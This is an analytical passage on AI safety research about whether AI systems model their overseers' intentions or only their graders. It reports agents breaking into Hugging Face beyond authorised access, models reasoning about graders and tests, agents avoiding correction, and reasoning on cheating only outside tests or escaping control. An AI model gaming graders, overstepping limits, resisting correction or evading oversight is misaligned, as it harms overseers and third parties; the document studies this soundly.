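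An AI's overconfidence can also stop it from asking for help. Suppose a model has written software that is worth +10 if it works and −10 if it doesn't, and an expert could check it for 3 units. If the model puts the chance of success at 73%, which is GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate, releasing the software immediately seems to be worth 4.6 and having it checked only 4.3, so the model releases it. At the actual success rate of 35%, releasing it unchecked loses 3 units on average, while having it checked would have gained 0.5.

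## Would it model its overseers' intentions?

An AI's overseers are the people and institutions that train it, test it, correct it or can shut it down. Their intentions can differ from what they measure, and both can differ from what they will do if displeased.

Suppose the company's AI makes steel beams. Its owners intend the beams to hold up a structure for decades, but they can't wait that long to judge the AI's work. Instead, a machine tests each beam for a minute, and the AI gets a point for each beam that passes. If the structure later fails, the owners may retrain the AI or switch it off. The AI could know exactly how the machine works without knowing what the beams are for. Even if it knew their purpose, it might not know whether the owners would ever act on a failure.

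### Which facts can matter to a decision?

A diagram alone can sometimes show that a fact is worth nothing to an agent. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use *causal influence diagrams* to predict what a trained AI would have a reason to learn. Each diagram has a node for the agent's decision, a node for its utility, and nodes for everything else that matters. An arrow from one node to another means that the first may affect the second. An arrow from a fact to the decision means that the agent knows that fact when it chooses.

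To test a fact, we add an arrow from it to the decision, as if the agent knew it. If the fact would then provide no further information about the agent's utility, given the agent's choice and everything else it knows, the value of information is zero.

The formal version of this question is called *d-separation*. Two nodes are d-separated if something blocks every path between them, whichever way the arrows on the path point. Whether a path is blocked depends on what the agent knows:

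- **Chains.** Bad ore makes bad steel, and bad steel makes weak beams. Once the AI knows how good the steel is, the ore reveals nothing more about the beams, so knowing the middle of a chain blocks the path.
- **Common causes.** A cold night delays both the steel delivery and the concrete. Once the AI knows that the night was cold, the late steel reveals nothing more about the concrete, so knowing the common cause also blocks the path.
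- **Common effects.** A beam breaks if the steel is bad or the load is too heavy. Normally the load reveals nothing about the steel. But if the AI knows that a beam broke under a light load, it can infer that the steel was probably bad. Knowing a common effect therefore opens a path that was blocked before.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university that uses a program to predict its applicants' grades. They assume that race affects which school a student attends, and that the school affects the student's grades. Adding race to the program's inputs doesn't improve its predictions if the school is already included, but it can if the university withholds the school.

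There is a proof that, for a single decision, no test using only the diagram can do better. If the test leaves a path open, some numbers that fit the diagram give the fact a positive value. But the test can't show how large that value is, and in a particular case it may be zero. The result also depends on the diagram being right. If an arrow is missing, a fact may look useless when it isn't.

### When only the score counts

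Suppose the owners want the beams either for a seaside bridge or for an inland warehouse. Their purpose influences whether they test the beams for bending or for rust. The AI chooses the steel, and its utility is the number of beams in every hundred that pass. The diagram has two main paths:

- purpose → test → score
- choice of steel → beams → score

If the AI knows which test the owners use, there is also an arrow from the test to its choice of steel. The purpose is connected to the score only through the test, so once the AI knows the test, learning the purpose would give it no further information about its score and would have no value to it.

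If the AI doesn't know the test, the path is open and the purpose becomes a clue. Suppose the two kinds of steel perform as follows:

| Steel | Beams in 100 that pass the bending test | Beams in 100 that pass the rust test |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 90 | 40 |
| Coated | 60 | 80 |

Owners are equally likely to want a bridge or a warehouse. They choose the rust test 80% of the time if they want a bridge and 20% of the time if they want a warehouse. An AI that knows neither the purpose nor the test does best with coated steel, which scores 70 on average. If it learns the purpose, it can choose coated steel for a bridge and hard steel for a warehouse, and its average rises to 78. If it learns the test instead, its average rises to 85, and also learning the purpose doesn't raise it further.

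So the AI has a good reason to study the test closely, including features that the owners never thought about. It would benefit from knowing whether the machine presses only on the middle of each beam, but not from knowing why anyone wanted to test the beams.

If the score depends only on the test, training gives no direct reward for understanding the purpose, just as MuZero's training gave none for predicting the screen. Two AIs that treat the test the same way get the same reward, even if only one understands what the beams are for.

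### When the owners can respond

The purpose becomes relevant again if the owners will judge the beams by what they meant and can act on their judgment. This adds another path to the diagram:

- purpose → owners' response → future score

An AI that knows how it is tested can still have a reason to model its owners' intentions. Suppose the AI knows that its owners use the bending test, and it must order one kind of steel for two years. Hard steel scores 90 a year and coated steel scores 60. If the beams are for a bridge, hard steel will rust, and the owners will shut the AI down after a year. If they are for a warehouse, either steel is good enough.

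| Steel | Total score if the beams are for a bridge | Total score if they are for a warehouse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 90 | 180 | 135 |
| Coated | 120 | 120 | 120 |

An AI that doesn't know what the steel is for orders hard steel and gets 135 points on average. If it knows the purpose, it orders coated steel for a bridge and hard steel for a warehouse and gets 150, so knowing the purpose now adds 15 points.

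That value depends on the owners' power. Perhaps they won't notice the rust, or won't be able to shut the AI down:

| Chance that the owners shut the AI down over a rusty bridge | Value of knowing the purpose |
|---|---|
| 100% | 15 |
| 80% | 6 |
| 60% | 0 |
| 0% | 0 |

Once the chance of being stopped falls below two in three, hard steel is the better choice even for a bridge, so the AI gains nothing by knowing the purpose. It therefore loses interest in what its owners meant while they are still more likely than not to stop it. An AI with more to lose would stay interested at lower chances of a shutdown. If it had to order steel for 20 years, the purpose would be worth knowing as long as the chance of a shutdown after the first year was above about 35%.

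Even when the purpose is worth knowing, the AI needs only a coarse model of it. It must know whether rust will displease the owners, but not that the bridge will connect an island to a hospital. If it already knew how the owners would respond to every possible beam, that knowledge would block the new path too, and knowing the purpose would again be useless.

In practice, no AI could have a complete list of how its overseers would respond, because people also react to failures that nobody has imagined. An AI that knows what its overseers are trying to achieve can predict their reactions to new cases far better than one that has memorised their past complaints. This is the best argument for expecting an AI to learn its overseers' intentions in some depth. It applies most strongly to an AI that often does new things and has overseers who can tell when something has gone wrong.

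But an AI that fears correction may find it easier to avoid its overseers than to satisfy them. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simple game in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the program that calculates the reward mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the program. How the agent treats the user depends on how its designers built it:

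- An agent that judges its whole future by its current reward program, and foresees that a correction would change its behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that uses the same program but ignores the possibility of a correction has no reason to avoid the user. In this game, it ends up corrected and collects diamonds.
- An agent whose goal is to do what the user intends, and which trusts the user's corrections, goes to the user as soon as possible to find out what that is.

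The agent that avoids the user has to know that a correction is likely, but it doesn't have to know what the user would want instead of rocks. So the prospect of correction gives an AI a reason to understand its overseers only if it can't easily escape the correction, or if its goal already depends on what they want.

### What models write about their graders

If this argument applies to real systems, reinforcement learning should make models attend closely to how people score them and much less to why people score them that way. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can check what the models mention.

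OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, did this for part of the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. This part was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves well when it has an incentive not to. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that the share of answers on these evaluations in which the model wrote that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment evaluations. On evaluations of its abilities, the share stayed at zero.

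The researchers also counted *metagaming*, their term for a broader habit of reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario itself. It became more common in both kinds of evaluation. In one scenario it increased even though the model's reasoning didn't get longer, so length doesn't explain the increase there.

One comparison comes close to directly testing decision-relevance. The researchers told the model that its test score would decide whether OpenAI released it. In one version, a score above a threshold would block release, and in the other, a score below the same threshold would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased during training only in the version that penalised high scores. There, a model pursuing both a high score and release had to consider which mattered more. In the other version, doing its best served both aims, so reasoning about the evaluation couldn't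 change what it should do.

The model's picture of its overseers was rough in places. It used the name "Redwood", from the AI safety group Redwood Research, for almost anything connected with safety or testing. In the five scenarios that OpenAI studied most closely, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Its picture of what its overseers wanted could also be flexible. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Metagaming matters* describes how a model often finds an interpretation on which a harmful action is what its developers actually wanted. This should be harder for an AI that is well informed about its developers' purpose.

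These figures cover only what the model wrote, and it may have considered more. In a scenario about falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of answers late in this training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had begun to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing about oversight.

Beliefs about being tested seem to affect what models do. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert misbehaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and less common when they added it. This fits an AI that cares how its overseers respond, since such an AI would behave better when it expected to be watched.

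### The grader's wishes and the developer's wishes

A model could write a lot about its grader and still do what its developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created a conflict between what graders reward and what developers want. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's texts described a programming style that graders reward and OpenAI's leaders dislike. In the other copy's texts, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks.

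Suppose the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%. The researchers call this difference of 50 percentage points the *grader gap*. It measures how far the model follows the grader over OpenAI's leaders. The gap would be about zero if the model ignored both, and negative if it followed the leaders instead. The researchers also set the grader against the user and against an invented European law.

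They applied this procedure to versions of o3 from different points in its training, and the grader gap tended to grow over time. When they set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap stayed fairly flat and close to zero. The model's honesty also came to depend much more on what it thought the grader rewarded. In one test, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without that tool. Late in training, whether it kept its promise depended heavily on whether it had read that graders reward honesty or success.

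To check that the gap measured what they thought it did, the researchers tried the procedure on a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

In another example, a late version of o3 was asked for a random odd number. It saw a mention of a grader that rewarded even numbers in a stray block of data, and answered "4". It had understood the request but disregarded it. This result qualifies the prediction about coarse models. Training that rewards a score may leave a model with a good understanding of what people want but teach it to act on something else.

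Like OpenAI's models, Anthropic's Claude models show such signs, according to two Anthropic reports that Højmark and colleagues cite. In a sample of Claude Opus 4.8's training episodes, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity found awareness of a grader in about 5%. Claude Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its training tasks for reward, and this sometimes affected its behaviour. Neither finding shows that the models preferred the grader's wishes to anyone else's.

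### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's designers estimated that 30–40% of the target programs couldn't be broken into that way.

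OpenAI let METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and the records of 97 showed an interest in the program that would score them. The main motive seemed to be understanding or reaching that program for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts for about 30.

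The agents had thought about the scoring in great detail but got it wrong. They had already worked out the flags. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed a program would check their records to see whether they had used the permitted weakness. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had. If they had known this, they would have had no use for the information they were looking for at Hugging Face.

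Their mistake was hard to correct because an agent normally stopped running once it had submitted its answer, so it couldn't see the result and tell the others. Like the factory-building AI that was wrong about the law, the agents used a false belief to decide what was worth finding out, and put enormous effort into the wrong question.

The agents knew much more about what their overseers intended than an indifferent AI would need to. Their instructions limited them to one weakness in one program, and METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Agents occasionally held back on ethical grounds. One vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this manipulative. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

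The agents showed little interest in how people might respond. They often reasoned about automatic security checks that would block their next step, but very rarely about whether a human would notice. METR found between three and six records, out of about 1,300, in which an agent considered alerting anyone to what was happening, and no agent did so. After Hugging Face began to lock them out, one agent concluded that an error message probably came from an overloaded service and decided to wait.

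We would expect this of agents that see the scoring program as the only thing that affects their success. It would also be a serious misjudgment for any agent that hoped to keep running, because people responded by cutting off the agents' access. The evidence doesn't show whether the agents judged human intervention unlikely or never considered it.

METR's investigators had six days with the data, so they relied on AI agents to read most of it and didn't check the classification of motives in detail. They also warn that many of the agents in the attack had no clear idea how it would help them. The 97 agents weren't independent, since they all read the same messages and could pick up one another's aims. About 95% of the agents involved came from a single research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The incident is strong evidence that agents can become preoccupied with how they are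 scored, but weak evidence of how often this happens.

### Did they learn it from rewards or from reading?

Models may know about graders because people have written about them, just as they know where chess grandmasters were born. The name "Redwood" almost certainly came from such writing, and the ExploitGym agents took their mistaken idea of the scoring from a paper. So what models know about their overseers may not come from rewards at all.

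Højmark and colleagues' experiment helps separate the two explanations. They gave the same kinds of invented documents to versions of o3 from early and late in its training, and the later versions sided with the grader more. Reading alone can't explain that difference. The timing of safety training doesn't seem to explain it either. OpenAI also saw more reasoning about reward when it gave extra capabilities training to models that had already had safety training, as noted in a comment on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*. But these results concern how models *use* information about graders. A model might learn about graders from text, and then learn from rewards that this information is useful.

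To find out where the knowledge itself comes from, researchers could build a grader with several odd features. They would describe some of the features in the model's pretraining text and leave others out, and let only some of them affect the reward. After reinforcement learning, they would question the model about each one:

| Feature of the grader | If models learn from text | If models learn from rewards |
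|---|---|---|
| In the text, but never affects the reward | The model knows it | The model doesn't know it |
| Not in the text, but affects the reward | The model doesn't know it | The model knows it |

Researchers could test knowledge of intentions in a similar way, by giving several copies of a model the same documents about what its developers want and then training the copies under overseers with different powers. Some overseers would correct the model according to those documents, and others would only apply a fixed score. If an AI models its overseers' intentions only while they have power over it, the copies under a fixed score should become worse at predicting what the developers would want in new situations. If the knowledge comes from text and training doesn't change it, all the copies should do about equally well.

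The two explanations also lead to different expectations about an AI whose overseers have lost control of it. An AI that had learned about them only because they could correct it might never have had more than a rough idea of what they meant, whereas one that had learned from their writing could still explain in detail what they intended when they wrote it.

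## Should safety plans rely on what an AI knows, or on what it does not?

An AI can do great harm to people it knows almost nothing about. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent whose universe consists of separate regions. The agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities for the final states of those regions. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if it values every state of that region equally. It can still take resources from such a region and use them elsewhere.

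Suppose the company's AI wants factory output everywhere except in one valley, which it doesn't care about. Its best plan without the valley's resources yields 1,000 units. If it covers the valley with solar panels, it recovers the energy used to build them and has enough left to produce 20 more units elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that in such a case every optimal plan takes resources from the valley. This is still true if the AI cares a little about the valley, so that the valley's best state is worth 5 units more to it than the worst, because taking the resources gains 20 units.

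Benson-Tilsen and Soares disagree with people who expect a powerful AI to leave humanity alone because there is so much more energy elsewhere in space. They argue that the AI could use that energy and the Earth's too. It would spare the Earth only if taking resources here used up more than it gained. They think this is unlikely because each square metre of land gets about 10 million joules of sunlight a day. Similarly, the AI would trade with people only as long as it gained more by trading than by taking.

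Such an agent needs to know very little about the region it strips. In the paper's simplest example, each region is a string of 0s and 1s, and the agent wants 1s in the regions it cares about. It can destroy any bit to gain one unit of energy, or use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If there are enough 0s elsewhere, it destroys all the bits, or all but one, in a region it is indifferent to.

Burning a 0 yields the same energy as burning a 1. In the regions it cares about, the agent must know which bits are 0s so that it can change them, but in the other region it only needs to know how many bits are left. If those bits recorded everything about the people who lived there, the agent could burn them all without reading them.

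The model assumes that the agent always finds the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that this is close to assuming omniscience, so the model can't predict when a more limited AI would start to behave this way. The model also leaves out resistance from inhabitants. An AI that expected sabotage would need to know who might carry it out, but it wouldn't need to know what the valley meant to them.

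A blind spot can also be harmless in training and dangerous in use. Suppose the AI learned to control the vents in a simulated steelworks with nobody inside. It treats a person and a stack of crates as obstacles of the same size, and this never lowered its score in training. In a real steelworks, it might blow hot air at a worker as readily as at crates. If its goal includes preventing injuries, it now has a reason to tell people from crates, but it may not discover this until it has burned someone. KataGo's mistake about rings of stones similarly did little harm until an opponent exploited it.

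### Would it understand us, and would it see through our tests?

Optimists and pessimists about AI both sometimes assume that a very capable AI would be accurate about everything. The optimists expect it to understand what people meant by their instructions, and the pessimists expect it to recognize every test.

The optimists' assumption is most plausible for everyday requests, which language models already handle well. But *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (2022) warns against inferring too much from reliable answers. People usually assume that others represent the world roughly as they do, which works because other people have similar minds. We can't assume the same of a chatbot, which may lack common human inclinations such as affection for babies. It could agree with us about every familiar case and then classify a new one quite differently.

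An AI has little reason to work out what people meant if its goal doesn't depend on their meaning and they can't punish it for misunderstanding. So a plan that relies on the AI understanding what people meant has to give it a reason to find out, as well as a reason to care.

The AI that people most need to test also has the strongest reason to learn to recognise tests. Suppose an AI would gain 10 units by cheating on a real job but lose 100 by cheating in a test, because its overseers would retrain it. If it can't tell the two apart, cheating is worthwhile only when it thinks the chance that it is being tested is below about 9%. If half of all situations are tests, it therefore behaves well in all of them. Learning to recognise tests would let it cheat in the half that are real, for an average gain of 5 units per situation. An AI with no wish to cheat would gain nothing by learning this.

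An AI can have a reason to recognise tests and still get it wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face thought hard about how a program would score them and still believed in a check that didn't exist. But a cheating AI doesn't have to recognise every test, because it can behave well whenever it is in doubt and wait for a situation that clearly isn't a test.

Overseers could make real jobs look enough like tests that the AI can never be sure which it is facing. This deters an AI from cheating for small gains. But if it could gain 10,000 units by cheating once, cheating would serve its goals better unless it was at least 99% sure it was in a test. An AI with a chance to escape human control permanently might therefore take it even if it thought it was probably being tested.

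### Asking an AI what it knows

If an AI knows that something is wrong, people could try to get it to tell them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A part of the AI called the predictor predicts what the camera will show if a plan is carried out. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI looks for plans whose videos they would like. But it might find a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

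To prevent this, engineers could add a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on simple cases in which people already know the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in harder ones. The trouble is that two very different reporters could do equally well in training:

| Reporter | How it answers | Answer after an obvious theft | Answer after a theft hidden from the camera |
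|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | It puts what the predictor knows into human terms | The diamond is gone | The diamond is gone |
| Human simulator | It works out what a person would believe after watching the video | The diamond is gone | The diamond is there |

Mistakes in the training answers make this problem worse, because training then favours the human simulator. If the people who write the answers get 10 out of 1,000 wrong, a perfect human simulator still matches all 1,000, while a perfect direct translator matches only 990.

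Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to make training favour the translator, and found a way each could fail. One was to penalise complicated reporters, since a human simulator must contain a whole model of how people think. But if the predictor describes the vault in far more detail than people do, translating its description could be even more complicated. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

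Even a perfect translator can report only what the predictor knows. Suppose a robot arm swaps the diamond for a fake that would look identical in every video the camera could record. The predictor's training penalty would then be the same whether or not it distinguished the two. It might still track the swap as a by-product of modelling the robot arm, but training wouldn't require this.

Christiano and colleagues don't claim to solve this problem. They have no formal definition of knowledge, but they list some signs that an AI knows a fact. For example, the fact should have observable effects, and something in the AI's calculations should track the fact in a way that reduces the training penalty. Their proposal is therefore about knowledge that was useful in training.

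They also hope that fairly simple questions will be enough. If an AI can truthfully tell people whether they are safe and healthy, those people can leave harder questions about what they want to their wiser future selves. Asking only simple questions makes the plan more realistic, because an AI that predicts what people do will usually need to know whether they are alive and well.

Other plans also depend on knowledge that may be missing. Richens and colleagues' method of extracting a world model from an agent's choices can't recover a probability that never affects those choices. Another plan is to find an AI's existing concept of human values and make that its goal. But if the AI has only needed to predict complaints, the closest concept engineers find may be of people not complaining. An AI with that goal could achieve it by frightening everyone into silence.

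An AI may not even have a concept of individual people to find. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions from strange principles about how ideas spread, without referring to anyone's preferences or beliefs. They expect it could still predict what a particular person would say. Its answers about Ruth, who lives by the river, might therefore sound sensible even if it had no settled view of what she wanted.

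### Checking whether the knowledge is there

Researchers can look for missing knowledge by building test cases where they know the truth. They could stage some swaps that leave a real diamond in the vault and others that leave a fake, then train a simple program to detect from the predictor's internal activity whether the diamond is real, and test it on new swaps. If the program does no better than chance, the predictor may lack this knowledge, or may store it in a form the program can't read.

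To check whether an AI has a concept of human welfare, researchers could compare its internal activity when it considers two residents who behave alike but differ in how well they are doing. Neither complains, one because she is content and the other because the company has lied to him about the poison in the river. If nothing in the AI's internal activity distinguishes them, making its concept of a satisfied resident into its goal won't protect the resident who was lied to.

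Further training is another check, because a network usually relearns something it was trained to hide much faster than it learns something new. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared models that had never read about certain dangerous areas of biology with models that had. Some of the second group also received *circuit breaking*, extra training that scrambles a network's internal activity when it deals with a forbidden subject. On ordinary tests, the models given circuit breaking and the models that had never read the material both seemed to lack much of the knowledge.

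The researchers then trained the models on unrelated Wikipedia articles. Models that had undergone circuit breaking quickly regained the suppressed knowledge, but models that had never read about the subject didn't improve. So if a model recovers an ability after training on unrelated material, it probably still had the knowledge before that training.

A model that doesn't recover an ability after one kind of training may still have it, since another kind might have revealed it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that attacks like theirs give only a lower limit on what a model can be made to do. Researchers can also check only the subjects they have thought of.

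### Keeping an AI ignorant of people

Other researchers have argued that an AI might be safer if it knew less. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant suggested putting more effort into AI that doesn't model people's preferences or judgement. Their main reason is that people can test such an AI more reliably.

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a transport system for a new city. Suppose half of its possible designs are good, and human auditors approve 90% of the good ones. If the AI knows nothing about the auditors, they might approve only 10% of the bad designs, so an approved design would be good 90% of the time. If the AI has learned what impresses them, they might approve 80% of the bad designs, and an approved design would be good only 53% of the time. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the AI in the second case to a student who prepares for an exam by studying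 past papers instead of the subject.

Some of the problem remains even if the AI knows nothing about people. Auditors who keep rejecting bad designs and adjusting the AI may eventually get a bad design that fools them by accident. Kumar and Garrabrant think the pressure toward such designs is weaker in this case than when an AI uses its knowledge of the auditors every time it makes a design.

They also worry that a programming error could reverse an AI's goal, in which case a goal about solving puzzles would be better than one about what people like. An AI that understands people well can also more easily find the mistakes they are likely to make and use those mistakes to manipulate them.

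But Kumar and Garrabrant admit that an AI that knows nothing about people may not be very useful. A transport system is for passengers, so even a description of the task contains information about them. A puzzle can reveal something about whoever wrote it. People who monitor an AI's reasoning and correct it are also teaching it about themselves. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop a model of people than one trained on human writing. Today's language models learn from human writing, so keeping an AI ignorant of people would require a very different approach to building it.

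Arbital defines Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie" as an AI that models minds only in certain approved ways, so it could still know some things about people. It is named after psychologists who avoided discussing what went on inside people's heads. Such an AI might be brilliant at engineering but poor at deceiving its programmers. It could either detect when a problem was about to involve modelling a mind, or rely on people to approve every new subject before modelling it. People would struggle to keep up if a new subject came up every second.

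The wider idea is *epistemic exclusion*, which means preventing an AI from modelling some part of reality as accurately as it could. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, noted that nobody had worked out how to do this, and that most facts are connected to many others. In his example, an AI that was kept from modelling your basement but predicted everything else in the world very well would probably build something that wasn't technically a model of the basement but did the same job. Similarly, an AI that was good at mathematics could hardly avoid learning whether 333 is prime if asked to multiply 3 by 111.

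Suppose the company forbids its AI to model the residents' opinions but still wants it to predict when lorries will arrive. Protesters sometimes block the road, so the AI's predictions improve when it adds a number for "road friction". Because this number goes up after an angry town meeting and down after the company makes a concession, the AI now has a model of public anger, even though it is labelled as something else.

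Yudkowsky thought that an exclusion might not need to be perfect. A poor model of people may be enough to prevent an AI from manipulating them, even if it picks up some knowledge about them. Other subjects are easier to exclude because they have fewer connections to everything else. Arbital gives the example of distant alien civilisations, which the AI could ignore without damaging the rest of its world model, since nobody has ever seen one. Christiano commented that the proposal for a behaviorist genie seemed too unlikely to become relevant to be worth thinking about while there were more urgent problems.

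### A shutdown button the AI doesn't care about

Designers could make a fact irrelevant to an AI's goal instead of hiding it from the AI. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) examines utility indifference, a method that aims to give an AI no reason to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button.

Suppose the AI expects 100 units of utility if it stays on and none if it shuts down, so it has a strong reason to disable its shutdown button. If its designers give it 100 units as compensation whenever someone presses the button, it expects 100 either way. It then has no reason to prevent people from pressing the button or to trick them into pressing it, and no reason to find out whether they plan to press it.

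Unfortunately, the AI also has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose the wire between the button and the AI is rusting, and repairing it would use up one unit. The AI expects 99 units if it repairs the wire, whether or not anyone presses the button, and 100 if it doesn't, so it lets the wire rust. It might not notice the rust, since knowing whether the button works would never improve its choices. If it builds another AI to help with its work, it has no reason to give that AI a button either.

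The robot in the off-switch game has a reason to keep its off switch working as long as it can still learn from the person's decision. An AI with utility indifference lets people switch it off even when it is certain of its goal, but those people have to maintain the switch themselves.

### Removing knowledge from the training data

The most developed way to keep an AI ignorant is to filter its training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this to make open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, less useful for building biological weapons. They searched the training data for documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed all of these documents, which were 8.42% of those in the main stage of pretraining. A milder version passed some documents to a second program that could tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology.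 The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The filtered models had 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They did no better than chance on questions that required judging each possible answer separately, and their knowledge of other subjects didn't noticeably suffer. They also resisted learning the missing material, even after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining were defeated with less than a tenth as much training.

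O'Brien and colleagues also tried to give models false beliefs by adding inaccurate documents about the subject. This worked no better than filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even inaccurate documents made the models more familiar with the subject's concepts, which helped them guess the answers.

A filtered model can still use knowledge that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the passage, but no combination of defences stopped an attack that both retrained the model and gave it the passage. The models were also fairly weak, and the researchers tested only whether the models could answer questions, not whether they could help anyone build a weapon.

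Later work suggests that more precise filtering can have a much larger effect. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they filtered out whole documents, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computing power.

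The effect grew with model size, but even the largest model was tiny by current standards. Larger models may also learn more from the few passages a filter misses. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

Data filtering is most promising for whole fields of science or engineering, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). It works less well for narrow scientific topics and for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. In one case, filtering the data for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was ineffective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields than for narrow behaviours.

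These results are discouraging for plans to keep an AI ignorant of its overseers. Documents about how laboratories test their models cover a narrow topic, but knowledge of human psychology is spread through almost everything people write. Developers may also have much simpler aims when they filter training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information, and leaves filters designed for particular harms to future work.

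### Which gaps would an AI leave open?

The models in these experiments only answered questions. They had no goals that the missing biology would have served, and they couldn't look for it. Suppose instead that an AI agent has a task on which the missing knowledge would gain it 50 units of value, and that finding the relevant papers online would lose it one. It has the same reason to look them up as to look up the price of steel. Without access to the papers, it might still work out some of their contents from harmless facts. Casper and colleagues list whether models can do this as an open question.

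The same weakness affects every plan that relies on ignorance. If a gap in an AI's knowledge makes it choose worse by its own standards, the AI has a reason to fill it:

| What people want the AI not to know | When the AI would gain by finding out |
|---|---|
| How its overseers think | Whenever they can help it or get in its way |
| How to make a dangerous virus | When a task or one of its goals requires it |
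| What distant aliens are like | Almost never, if they can't affect its goals |
| Whether anyone will press its shutdown button | Never, if the compensation is exactly right |

Unfortunately, an indifferent AI would have the most reason to fill the gaps in its knowledge that protect people. It has a reason to learn how to manipulate its overseers, because it loses opportunities if it doesn't know how, but it can stay ignorant of what would be good for them indefinitely without losing anything.

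Designers could penalise the AI for knowing certain things, as the owners did when they made their AI count knowledge of residents' private opinions as a loss of 20 units. This works as long as the knowledge is worth less than 20 units to the AI. If the knowledge could win it a contract worth 1,000, the AI would accept the penalty. It might also avoid the penalty by getting the same information in a form the rule doesn't cover, such as its number for road friction.

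An AI may also leave a gap in its knowledge because it doesn't notice the gap or wrongly thinks it doesn't matter. That could protect people for a while, but a single surprise might prompt the AI to look for what it's missing. Plans that rely on ignorance are therefore safest when the missing knowledge wouldn't help the AI achieve its goal. Designers who can give an AI such a goal have already solved part of the problem that its ignorance was meant to solve.

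Even temporary ignorance can be useful if overseers can watch the AI try to overcome it. An AI that knew nothing about human psychology would have to learn it, perhaps by searching for books on persuasion or running small experiments on its users. Its overseers might notice this before the AI had learned enough to hide it. They would get no such warning from an AI that had learned psychology in pretraining.
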